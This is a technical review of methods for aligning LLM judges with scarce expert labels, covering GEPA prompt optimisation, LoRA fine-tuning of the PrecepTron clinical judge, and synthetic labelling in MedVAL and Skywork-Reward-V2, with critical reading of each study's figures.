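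Developers often improve a prompt by reading the judge's mistakes and changing its instructions. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, automates this process. The judge runs on a small batch of labelled cases, and for each case a scoring function returns a score and a sentence about what went wrong. A second model, usually a stronger one, reads this feedback and rewrites the prompt. GEPA tests the new prompt on a small batch and, if it looks promising, on more of the validation data. It keeps several prompts that do well on different cases, so it can keep one that handles a rare kind of error even if that prompt's average score is lower. The process repeats until the budget runs out.

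Susnjak (2026), in *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, applied GEPA to choosing papers for a systematic review of software defect prediction. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, screened the papers, and GPT-5 mini rewrote its prompt. Susnjak kept the review's inclusion criteria fixed and let GEPA change only the instructions for applying them. This is a sensible precaution in specialist work, where a rewrite that improves the score might otherwise loosen a clinical or legal standard.

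The scoring function can also encode which errors matter most. Here a correct decision scored 1, wrongly including a paper scored 0.4, and wrongly excluding one scored 0, because a reviewer can discard an irrelevant paper later but may never find a missing one. For a medical judge, passing a dangerous answer could similarly score lower than failing a safe one.

The improvement was very small. With the best of four budgets, average F1 on held-out papers rose from 0.840 to 0.848 across five random splits of the data, a gain no larger than its standard deviation. The smallest budget raised the share of relevant papers found from 90% to 94%, but it also sent more irrelevant ones to human reviewers. The largest budget did not give the best F1. The starting prompt already described the task in detail and the experiment covered only one review, so GEPA may help more when the original instructions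 are poor.

### When the cases change

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied what happens when a developer keeps tuning the prompt as new cases arrive. They simulated streams of 500 chatbot replies from online shopping and scored each judge by its average distance from human ratings. The mix of ratings changed abruptly after item 214, as it might if a chatbot improved or attracted different users.

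The table shows how much each tuning method reduced the error of GPT-5.4-nano, compared with the original prompt, on one of the three kinds of stream. Negative numbers mean that the tuned prompt did worse. Each number is the median of three runs:

| Tuning method | Before the change | Just after it | After the next tuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric | 54% | −8% | −4% | 32% |
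| Selecting examples | 11% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| GEPA, then selecting examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |

Rewriting the rubric worked best at first, but did worse than no tuning when the cases changed, probably because the rewritten rubrics had become too specific to the earlier cases. Selecting examples gave a smaller but steadier gain with this judge, and combining GEPA with examples held up best just after the change. The methods ranked differently with another judge, Gemma 4, so a developer can't assume the best method for one model will suit another.

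Rewriting the prompt soon after errors increased also helped. The average error over the whole stream was 0.47 points on a five-point scale when a run of recent errors triggered the rewriting, compared with 0.53 when it followed a fixed schedule. But Kleinkop and colleagues gave the system a human rating for every reply as soon as the judge had scored it. A hospital or law firm would have far fewer ratings, and they would often arrive weeks later. It would probably need to set aside some expert time each month to check new cases, and keep the original prompt for comparison.

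### Noise and overfitting

Small gains from revising a prompt are hard to distinguish from chance, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same answer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) tuned the prompt for a judge of short machine-written moral reflections. Six co-authors had written 120 reviews of 83 reflections, and an AI agent helped revise the prompt about 50 times. Kappa between the judge and the reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55, but rerunning the same prompt could change kappa by about 0.13.

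A gain of 0.18 is larger than that, so the prompt probably did improve. A single revision that raised kappa by 0.05 would be little evidence of improvement. The team tested one change at a time, ignored small movements in kappa, and rejected revisions that gave the right score for the wrong reason. Checking the reason is useful when labels are scarce, because an expert's written notes contain more information than the score alone.

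Some judge models are more consistent than others across repeated runs. Granqvist and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same questions and measured agreement between the runs with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings. It was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. Repeating each verdict and taking the majority reduces this variation without using expert time.

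Repeated runs don't prevent overfitting, which happens when a prompt fits the particular labels used to tune it. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each of which would agree with experts 75% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will agree with experts on nearly 90% of a validation set of 30 labels by luck. With 300 labels, it would agree on about 80%. Similar prompts make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller in practice, but Susnjak warns that GEPA can overspecialize when the validation set is very small.

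With 60 expert labels, a developer might therefore use 30 for tuning and keep 30 for a single final test. The test result will have a wide margin of error, but reporting it is more honest than reporting the best of 20 results on all 60 labels.

### What experts leave out

Experts often apply exceptions they haven't written down. In the drug-discovery study, the judge without examples was stricter than the experts on completeness in all seven cases where they differed. In four of these, ChatInvent's table lacked a column, required by the instructions, showing how similar each new molecule was to the original. In two of those four, an expert noted the missing column but still rated the answer "complete". Granqvist and colleagues think the judge followed the wording of the instructions, while the experts considered whether the answer was useful in practice.

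A developer can ask the experts why they excused the omission and add the reason to the rubric. If they reply that the column matters only when a chemist must choose between many molecules, the judge has a rule it can apply. If they can say only that the answer seemed good enough, examples may convey the standard better than another instruction. Adding the examples reduced the seven disagreements to five, although that count includes the questions the examples came from.

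Comments are similarly incomplete, because an expert who leaves a passage unmarked may have approved of it, thought the problem too small to mention, or run out of time. A rubric based only on comments will tend to describe what experts object to and miss what they tolerate, so it helps to collect some comments on good answers too.

### Criteria that change during grading

Experts also revise their criteria as they grade outputs, though they need criteria to start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem. A physician might begin by checking only whether a reply names the right drug, then start checking doses too after reading a reply that names it but gives ten times the usual dose.

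This makes early labels unreliable as training examples. If the physician began checking doses after 40 of 100 answers, some of the first 40 may have passed with a wrong dose. A judge that marks those answers as failures will look mistaken, and a tuning loop may rewrite its prompt to ignore doses. Minder and colleagues had this problem with their own reviews, which they discussed and added to while the guidelines were still changing. They had to recalculate some of their agreement figures afterwards and describe the figures as illustrative.

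It is therefore better to revise the criteria early, on a small pilot set, and then freeze them before collecting most of the labels. The experts can regrade the pilot answers under the final rubric, which takes less time than grading new answers because they have already read the pilot ones. If they later find another serious kind of error, the developer should add a criterion for it, have the experts recheck the affected labels, and test the judge again on fresh answers.

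## How is a judge fine-tuned on a small set of expert scores?

Experts can't always state the rule behind a score, so a developer can't always write it into a prompt. Fine-tuning uses the scores instead. The developer collects answers that experts have scored, and a training algorithm adjusts the judge model's weights to bring its scores closer to the experts'. The developer needs to be able to change the model's weights, which usually means using an open-weight model smaller than the leading commercial ones.

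Few medical projects have fine-tuned a judge on a small set of expert scores. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 11 of 49 studies used supervised fine-tuning, and four used LoRA or a compressed version of it. The most detailed example with scarce labels is PrecepTron, a judge of clinical reasoning. Researchers at Harvard Medical School, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and other institutions presented it in September 2026 in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*.

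### The GRAND-ROUNDS scores

To train and test PrecepTron, the team assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies. Eleven physicians gave the scores. The answers they scored came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The team used five tasks:

| Task | What physicians scored | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | A list of possible diagnoses | 0–5 |
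| Diagnostic cases | Diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and next steps | 0–19 |
| Management cases | Decisions about tests and treatment | Varies by question |
| Consultation notes | A summary of the case and the reasoning behind the diagnosis | 0–10 |
| Emergency cases, from Beth Israel Deaconess | A list of possible diagnoses | 0–5 |

The team first gave three commercial models the published rubrics and no examples. None agreed with physicians on all five tasks as closely as physicians agreed with one another. On the diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 28%. Claude gave the lowest scores of the three on the journal cases, averaging 71% against the physicians' 88%, and the highest on the emergency cases, averaging 82% against their 78%.

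### How LoRA works

A language model stores most of what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. The method introduced in *LoRA* (2021) leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the size of the change.

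If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it contains 25 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A contain 80,000 numbers each, so training adjusts 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% of the original count. The product BA is as large as W and can alter every entry, but only in a restricted pattern, because each row of BA is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A. The 2021 paper's hypothesis was that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change of this kind. B starts as all zeros, so the judge behaves exactly like the original model before the first training step.

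The restriction seems to reduce performance little when the dataset is small. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. LoRA generally did equally well on small and medium datasets. It did worse when there was more to learn than the added matrices could hold and, in some experiments, when each training step used a large batch of examples. Applying LoRA to all of a model's weight matrices also worked better than following the 2021 paper's recommendation to apply it only to the attention matrices. These experiments used general instruction and reasoning data, so they support the choice of LoRA for a judge but don't show how many expert scores a judge needs.

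LoRA is also practical for an organization with many rubrics, because the trained matrices, known as an adapter, are small files, and one server can keep many adapters for the same base model in memory.

### Training PrecepTron

PrecepTron's base model is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The team trained one adapter per rubric, four in total, with the journal and emergency cases sharing one. Each adapter has rank 16 and an α of 32, and covers all the main weight matrices in every layer. Training took three epochs (passes through the training data) on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. A hospital can run the judge on the same hardware without sending patient data elsewhere.

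The team divided the data by case, so all the answers to a case stayed on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the judge could have learned the correct diagnosis for a case during training and then seemed to grade new answers to that case well. The team used one fifth of each task's cases for training, or two cases if the task had fewer than ten.

The team trained the model to predict the physicians' consensus score. When there was no consensus, they used one of the physicians' individual scores, chosen at random.

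Most answers in these studies were good, so a model can reduce its errors quickly by giving nearly everything a high score, without learning what a poor answer looks like. The team therefore sorted the training answers into three bins, for scores in the bottom, middle and top third of the scale. It repeated answers from the smaller bins until each bin was as large as the largest one or had reached five times its original size.

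Suppose physicians have scored 93 answers, of which 5 are low, 18 are in the middle and 70 are high:

| Bin | Original answers | After resampling | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 25 | 5% | 15% |
| Middle | 18 | 70 | 19% | 42% |
| High | 70 | 70 | 75% | 42% |

The middle bin reaches the target of 70 because five times 18 is 90, but the low bin has only five answers, so it stops at 25. Without the cap, each low answer would appear 14 times per epoch. Even with the cap, each appears 15 times over three epochs, so one mistaken low score can have a large influence. It makes sense to have a second expert check the rarest scores before training.

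### Results on the five tasks

The table gives the agreement rate on held-out cases, with quadratic-weighted kappa in brackets. A score counted as agreement if it was within one point on the 0–5 scale, or within 10% of the full range on the other tasks.

| Task | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron | Best commercial judge | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | GPT-5, 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
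| Diagnostic cases | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | Gemini, 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Management cases | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | Claude, 84% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | Claude, 82% (0.81) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency cases | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | Claude, 91% (0.77) | 88% (0.66) |

The agreement rate rose on every task. The largest gain, from 46% to 61%, came from training on 93 scored answers to two diagnostic cases. Kappa on that task rose from 0.62 to 0.80, so the judge also got better at distinguishing strong answers from weak ones.

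PrecepTron's advantage over commercial models is less clear. It beat the best commercial model only on the journal cases. The best commercial model varied by task, and a developer would have needed expert labels to identify it. But Gemini alone, with no training, averaged 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.75 across the five tasks, compared with 81% and 0.74 for PrecepTron. The strongest argument for PrecepTron is that a much smaller model, running inside a hospital, can do about as well as a commercial one.

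On the emergency cases, kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 even though the agreement rate rose. This can happen when a judge makes fewer but larger mistakes. Suppose one judge is two points off on ten answers out of 100, and another is five points off on five. The second has the higher agreement rate, 95% against 90%, but its squared errors add up to 125 instead of 40. The average kappa over three training runs was 0.63, so the fall may be smaller than the main result suggests. Still, the original model already agreed with physicians as well as they agreed with one another on this task, and it's doubtful that training improved it.

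### Did balancing the scores help?

The team also trained the judge without resampling the data to balance it, and this version drifted towards the most common scores. On the consultation notes, its kappa was 0.51, compared with 0.72 for the version trained on balanced data. The agreement rate hardly differed between the two, so it did not reveal the drift.

Balancing made little difference elsewhere. These are averages over three training runs:

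| Task | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | 93% (0.73) | 95% (0.74) |
| Diagnostic cases | 60% (0.81) | 64% (0.81) |
| Management cases | 79% (0.76) | 77% (0.78) |
| Consultation notes | 79% (0.72) | 77% (0.51) |
| Emergency cases | 91% (0.63) | 93% (0.63) |

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, balancing prevented a serious failure on one task and had small effects, some positive and some negative, on the other four. These results support a more modest claim than the paper's, which presents balancing as the step that makes high agreement possible. Balancing needs no extra labels, so training with and without it takes only more computing time.

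The same experiment shows how much the results depend on chance. PrecepTron's kappa of 0.80 on the consultation notes came from a single training run, but the average over three runs was 0.72. A developer with few labels should train the judge several times and report the average.

### Fine-tuning against prompting

Neither of two prompting methods improved Qwen3-32B consistently. Adding five scored examples to the prompt lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%. GEPA, which has a model rewrite the prompt after reading the judge's errors, lowered agreement on the management cases from 72% to 63%. If a judge falls short, the team advises developers to fine-tune it "instead of prompting".

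This advice is broader than the experiment supports. GEPA had to split the training cases again, using some to write prompts and others to choose between them. The diagnostic and management tasks each had two training cases, which left one for each purpose. A prompt that suited one case could easily have failed on others. The team also didn't try examples or GEPA on Gemini, Claude or GPT-5, which may make better use of them than a 32-billion-parameter model.

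The team tried averaging the three commercial judges' scores. PrecepTron did better than this panel on the journal cases (92% against 83%) and the diagnostic cases (61% against 44%), and about as well on the other three tasks. The panel was weak on the diagnostic cases because two of its three members scored them far too harshly.

### How few is "a small number"?

The training sets contain 2 to 46 cases per task, but experts scored many answers for each case, so the case count understates their work. The two diagnostic cases, for example, supplied 93 scored answers. GRAND-ROUNDS contains 5,250 scored items. Excluding the unused sixth task and the test items leaves up to about 1,580 for training, or nearly 400 per adapter.

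Testing a judge also requires expert scores. For a new task, the team recommends that physicians score 50 to 100 answers from a handful of cases. It also recommends using about 20% of the cases for training and the rest for testing, the split it used. With 100 answers, this would leave only about 20 for training. The diagnostic result used 93 answers for training and 185 for testing. If each answer took ten minutes to score, a physician would need about 46 hours to score all 278.

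Training a judge on many answers to a few cases can teach it how strict the physicians are, how much they care about missing evidence, and when they accept a nearly correct answer, but not much about medicine outside those cases. This may be enough when the rubric already contains the medical content. The training answers should vary in quality. A strong model alone produces too few poor answers, so the team suggests including answers from weak models and, where relevant, human writers.

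### Reasons for caution about the agreement rates

The tolerance makes some of these rates easy to reach. Physicians gave the journal cases an average of 88%, or 4.4 out of 5. If all their scores were whole numbers, they must have given at least 80% of the answers a 3 or more. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would therefore have agreed with physicians at least 80% of the time, close to the untrained model's 82%. Kappa is a better guide here, and its rise from 0.55 to 0.71 suggests that PrecepTron learned to distinguish between answers.

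For the management cases, the team added up the scores for all the questions in a case before calculating the agreement rate, so a judge could be too generous on one question and too harsh on another and still count as correct. The team calculated kappa from the individual question scores, so the two figures for this task measure agreement at different levels.

Unreadable outputs also affect the comparison. If a judge failed to return a valid score after two retries, the team gave it the score farthest from the physicians'. For an answer that physicians had scored 15 out of 19, that would be 0. The penalty discourages developers from using unreliable judges, but it treats formatting failures as scoring errors. Fine-tuning on correctly formatted scores can teach a model to return valid output, so some of the improvement over the base model could come from better formatting.

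The judge was tested on only four held-out cases in the diagnostic task and three in the management task. The team's confidence intervals treat each scored answer, or each set of answers to a management case, as independent evidence. But answers to the same case tend to be similarly easy or hard to score, so the true uncertainty is greater than these intervals reflect. If the judge happened to do 20 points better than usual on one of the four diagnostic cases, the overall rate would rise by about five points.

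The comparison with physicians is also uneven, because only some answers had scores from two physicians. On the journal cases, the physicians' figure comes from 481 answers and PrecepTron's from 669, and the two groups of answers may have differed in difficulty. PrecepTron's scores were also compared with a settled or averaged score where one existed, while physicians' scores were compared with one another's individual scores, which vary more. PrecepTron's higher agreement rate on the consultation notes, 81% against 77%, is therefore not evidence that it judges better than a physician.

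A judge might learn the shortcut of rewarding the style of AI-written answers, since these often score well. The team checked for this by retraining the diagnostic adapter on human answers alone and found no sign of it.

When scoring cases it had not trained on, PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies. For instance, its scores for the emergency cases, like the physicians' scores, showed that diagnoses became more accurate between triage and admission. Researchers can therefore use it to test new models against an old study without reconvening the graders. However, its agreement with the studies does not independently confirm their findings, because it learned to score from the same groups of physicians and will be too lenient if they were.

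### High scores from the first words of a case

The team used PrecepTron, an automatic judge, to run an experiment that would otherwise have required thousands of physician scores. They gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case, then gradually more, and PrecepTron scored the answer at every step.

On 50 journal cases published after its training data ended, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of cases after seeing about the first 40 words or fewer. A full case runs to about 1,080 words. The share fell to 14% with a list of three diagnoses and 12% with only one. On four of five management questions, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points within the first 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and on three of them within the first ten.

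Some of this comes from weak questions and rubrics. A list of ten diagnoses gives a model many chances to guess correctly. One management question asked whether to drain fluid from the chest and abdomen of a patient with cirrhosis, so GPT-5 could give standard advice without using the rest of her history. A high score on such a task is poor evidence that a model can follow a case as it develops and revise its conclusions.

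PrecepTron's leniency is another part of the explanation. In one journal case, GPT-5 was told only that a 70-year-old woman had a racing heart and fatigue, and it listed three common causes of a fast heartbeat. The correct diagnosis was an abnormal passage between the gullet and the sac around the heart, caused by an earlier procedure. PrecepTron gave the answer 5 out of 5, which is supposed to mean that the list contained the correct diagnosis. The team calls this a borderline judgement, but it looks like a clear error. GPT-5 "solved" 14% of the 50 cases with three diagnoses, which is seven cases, and at least this one should not have counted.

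In one diagnostic case, GPT-5 was told little more than that a 63-year-old woman was increasingly tired. It suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression. The correct diagnosis was pernicious anaemia, yet PrecepTron gave the response at least 80% of the points. The rubric gives credit for reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, but GPT-5 had little evidence to reason from in two sentences.

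The experiment shows that the rubrics need re-examining. Physicians would have to score a sample of the short-text answers to establish how much of the problem comes from the rubrics and how much from the judge.

### A judge trained on 52,209 verdicts

*ClinConsensus* fine-tunes a judge on far more data to make a simpler decision. The benchmark contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Its developers at Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter the size of PrecepTron's, on 52,209 physician verdicts. They updated all its weights instead of using LoRA.

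Two groups of physicians provided the test verdicts. The first had 90 members, 80 of them residents, who are still in training. The second had 45 more senior physicians. The judges were tested on 82,500 verdicts about answers from 11 AI models that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Macro-F1 with the first group | Macro-F1 with the senior group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
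| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

Macro-F1 between the two groups of physicians averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model wrote the answers. The trained judge therefore agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other. Many of the physicians' disagreements were over whether an implied point met a criterion, as when an answer gave sound general advice but left out specifics such as the symptoms that call for emergency care. A model can learn from thousands of examples to judge such cases consistently.

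The 11 models were new to the judge, but its training data included physicians' judgments of other models' answers to the same 250 cases, using the same criteria. The result is good evidence that a judge can score a new AI system on an existing benchmark. It is weaker evidence that a judge can score answers to new cases, which PrecepTron's split by case was designed to test.

The 52,209 verdicts are also hard to call scarce, since at 30 verdicts per answer they amount to about 1,740 fully scored answers. Even before training, the small Qwen model agreed with physicians slightly more than GPT-5.1 did. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups.

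The benchmark nevertheless uses GPT-5.1 as its main judge, partly because it had not been trained on the physicians' verdicts. A system gets no credit for a case unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria, a threshold based on physicians' answers that other physicians scored. Because GPT-5.1 is a stricter judge than physicians are, an AI system has to give a better answer than a physician did to reach the same threshold.

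### When prompting did better

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about fine-tuning. Seven physicians had scored 200 AI-written summaries of patient records for accuracy, thoroughness, organization and six other qualities, although not every physician scored every summary. The team used 160 summaries for training and 40 for testing.

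Some models went through a second stage of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), to make them less lenient judges. DPO trains a model to favour a preferred response over a rejected response to the same prompt. Here the preferred response contained the physicians' median scores, and the rejected one contained the same scores raised by a point.

The table gives the intraclass correlation between the physicians' median scores and the judge's:

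| Judge | Instructions only | With examples | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | – | – |
| o3-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | – | – |

Prompting a stronger model clearly worked better than training a weaker one. Training improved Llama a lot, but Llama remained well behind every other model in the table. Mixtral's improvement was much smaller than the margin of error, even though on two GPUs each fine-tuning run took 24 hours and each DPO run took 60 hours. Using o3-mini cost about five cents per summary, while a physician paid $300 an hour cost $50 per summary.

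DPO doesn't seem to have worked as intended either. It was meant to make the judge stricter, but Llama's scores rose after it. Llama's typical score was two points below the physicians' after ordinary fine-tuning, and the typical difference was zero after DPO. Mixtral was typically one point too lenient before training and remained so after both stages.

### Why the studies may differ

The models performed very differently before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B was also among the weakest judges on GRAND-ROUNDS, with a kappa of 0.12 on the consultation notes. A model that can't find a wrong date in a patient's notes won't learn to do so from 160 scored summaries. Fine-tuning is more likely to help when a model already interprets the text correctly but scores it by a different standard from the experts, as Qwen3-32B probably did.

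The tasks differed in the same way. In Croxford and colleagues' study, a judge had to read inputs that were typically nearly 10,000 tokens long and compare each summary with several sets of notes. PrecepTron's training examples were at most 4,096 tokens long, and most of its rubrics specified what a good answer contained. Long inputs may also explain why adding examples to the prompt made three of the four models worse in the 2025 study, since each example included another patient's notes.

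Conflicting labels could have made learning harder as well. PrecepTron learned from one score per answer, which was the physicians' agreed score where they had one. Croxford and colleagues used each physician's scores separately, so a model might be trained on the same summary with several different sets of scores. They balanced the training data so that each physician had equal influence, but did not balance high and low scores.

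Mixtral may have learned too slowly. Croxford and colleagues used an automated search, within limits set by their hardware, to choose its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The rate was 0.0000001, while PrecepTron's peaked at 0.0002, 2,000 times higher. Mixtral made about 17 times as many passes through its data, but that would not make up for such a large difference. Croxford and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that a model as capable as Mixtral has nothing to gain from fine-tuning.

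PrecepTron's gains are largest against its own base model, while Croxford and colleagues emphasized the comparison with o3-mini. In both medical studies, training improved the weaker open models, but the best prompted commercial model did about as well as the trained models or better. A hospital that can use a commercial model securely should test one against its expert labels before training anything. If patient records have to stay on the hospital's own computers, the relevant comparison is between a local model before and after fine-tuning. The GRAND-ROUNDS results on that comparison are encouraging for all but the emergency cases.

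## Can machine-made labels stretch the expert ones?

Fine-tuning took hundreds of expert scores for PrecepTron and tens of thousands for the judge in *ClinConsensus*. Few specialist projects can collect that many, but a language model can label thousands of examples cheaply. These labels can replace much of the expert-labeled training data, but experts still need to label the test data, because a judge that agrees with another model may still disagree with experts.

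Developers get machine-made labels in three main ways. One is distillation, in which a stronger model scores the examples and a smaller judge learns to reproduce its scores. This gives a hospital a cheap judge that runs on its own computers, but Li and colleagues found distillation in only five of the 134 healthcare studies they examined.

Another way is to insert an error into a good text. If a developer changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" in correct discharge instructions, no physician has to confirm that the new version is wrong. The method also supplies plenty of dangerous errors, which are rare in ordinary collections.

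The remaining way gives experts a larger part. They label a small set, and a model consults those labels when it labels everything else.

### How MedVAL makes its training data

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-level validation of AI-generated medical text with scalable language models*, combined distillation with inserted errors. Their method, MedVAL, trains a judge to check whether an AI-written medical text is faithful to its source, such as a summary of a radiology report. The judge gives the text one of four risk levels, which physicians helped to define:

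| Level | Risk | What should happen to the text | Value in the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed | 0 |
| 2 | Low | Expert review optional | 0.33 |
| 3 | Moderate | An expert must review it | 0.67 |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite it | 1 |

For each source, MedVAL starts with a clean text, which is human-written if such a version exists and otherwise generated by GPT-4o. GPT-4o then writes another version at a randomly chosen risk level. At level 4, for example, it is instructed to include inconsistencies that could lead to unsafe clinical decisions.

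Next, GPT-4o grades both versions against the source. A filter compares these grades with the level that the instructions requested:

consistency = 1 − [c² + (e − δ)² + (e − c − δ)²] / 6

Here c is the grade of the clean text, e is the grade of the altered text, and δ is the requested level, all converted to the values in the table. The first two terms check each grade separately, and the last checks the gap between them. MedVAL keeps an example if its consistency is at least 0.9. If the requested level was 3, the filter works like this:

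| Grade of clean text | Grade of altered text | Consistency | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.89 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | No |

The new judge learns GPT-4o's grades rather than the requested levels, so the inserted errors serve only to check GPT-4o's grading. That check is loose. In the second row, a text that was meant to need expert review enters the training data as one for which review is optional. The filter would also keep a text with a level 2 error that GPT-4o had missed completely, and the judge would learn that the text carried no risk.

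The filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples. Aali and colleagues used them to train three small open-weight models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the original weights to four bits each. They also trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. No physician labelled any of the training data.

### The physicians' test

Twelve physicians graded 840 AI-written texts on the same four levels. The texts came from six tasks. Three of these, including translating hospital notes into Spanish, were absent from the training data. GPT-4o was usually told to insert errors at a random level so that the texts varied in quality, but the physicians saw only the source and the text, not the instructions.

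The physicians' grades show that the error requested for a text is a poor substitute for an expert label. About a quarter of the instructions were for a harmless text, but the physicians graded 37% of the texts level 1. So at least one in seven of the texts meant to contain an inconsistency had none that mattered to a physician.

The table compares each judge with the physicians before and after training. "Unsafe" means level 3 or 4.

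| Judge | F1 on the four levels | Unsafe texts caught | Safe texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.13 → 0.43 | about 95% → 56% | 9% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 → 0.47 | 65% → 79% | 67% → 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 → 0.53 | 64% → 75% | 86% → 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 → 0.54 | 81% → 83% | 78% → 85% |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 → 0.59 | 86% → 91% | 84% → 79% |

Every judge got better at choosing the exact level. Aali and colleagues also emphasize that average F1 for separating safe from unsafe texts rose from 0.66 to 0.83, but this overstates the improvement. Most of the rise comes from the smallest Llama, and without it the average goes from 0.79 to 0.83. The published accuracy figures also imply that this F1 measures how well a judge finds safe texts, so a judge that called everything safe would score 0.71. The smallest Llama's F1 rose from 0.15 to 0.81 because it stopped flagging nearly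 every text as unsafe, and it now misses more than two in five unsafe texts.

Qwen3-4B is better evidence for the method, since it caught more unsafe texts while passing almost as many safe ones. But if a hospital used it to check 1,000 texts, 50 of them unsafe, it would catch about 38 of the 50 and raise about 150 false alarms at the rates in the table.

Li and colleagues report that MedVAL reached a linearly weighted kappa of 0.67 on the four levels. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so it can be higher than an F1 that counts only exact matches. This is a good result for a judge trained without physician labels. The physicians still agreed more closely with one another. On the 90 texts that more than one of them had graded, their Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.85.

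The physicians' alpha was 0.75 on the simpler choice between safe and unsafe. Aali and colleagues compare this with F1 scores above 0.80 and suggest that the best judges are about as consistent as physicians, but F1, unlike alpha, does not correct for chance. Kappa calculated from their figures is about 0.59 for the trained Qwen3-4B and 0.69 for GPT-4o.

For the open-weight models, GPT-4o's labels helped more than the filter did. Training on all 2,000 examples raised Qwen3-4B's four-level F1 from 0.43 to 0.51, and training on only the filtered ones raised it to 0.53. GPT-4o mini was the exception, scoring 0.50 with all the examples and 0.54 with the filtered set. Filtering takes no expert time, so it is worth doing even for a small gain.

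### Letting expert labels guide a model

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to guide machine labelling on a much larger scale. They trained reward models, which score an answer with a single number and are mainly used to train chatbots. The training data were pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources, with the better answer in each pair labelled.

Their process starts with two sets of pairs. People verify the labels in the "gold" set, and language models label the "silver" set. Each round then has four steps:

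1. A reward model trains on the silver pairs and takes a test on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. It retrieves fewer for a pair that the reward model gets right, depending on how confident it was.
3. For each retrieved pair, the system finds similar gold pairs and puts them in a prompt as worked examples. Several language models then choose the better answer, each more than once, and the system combines their votes.
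4. The new machine labels join the silver set, and any new human labels join the gold set.

Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The system then filtered tens of millions more without human help, partly by checking them against a reward model trained only on the gold pairs. The final training set had 26 million pairs. The best model trained on it had eight billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8.

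A smaller experiment on the first round is more useful for a project with few experts. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points over unaided machine labelling, which closed less than half of the gap with human filtering.

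The quality of the human labels also mattered. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. Their labels added 3.2 points when they also had written guidance for each pair, search engines and other tools for checking facts. A clinic that asks its specialists for quick verdicts between appointments may therefore get little benefit from those verdicts.

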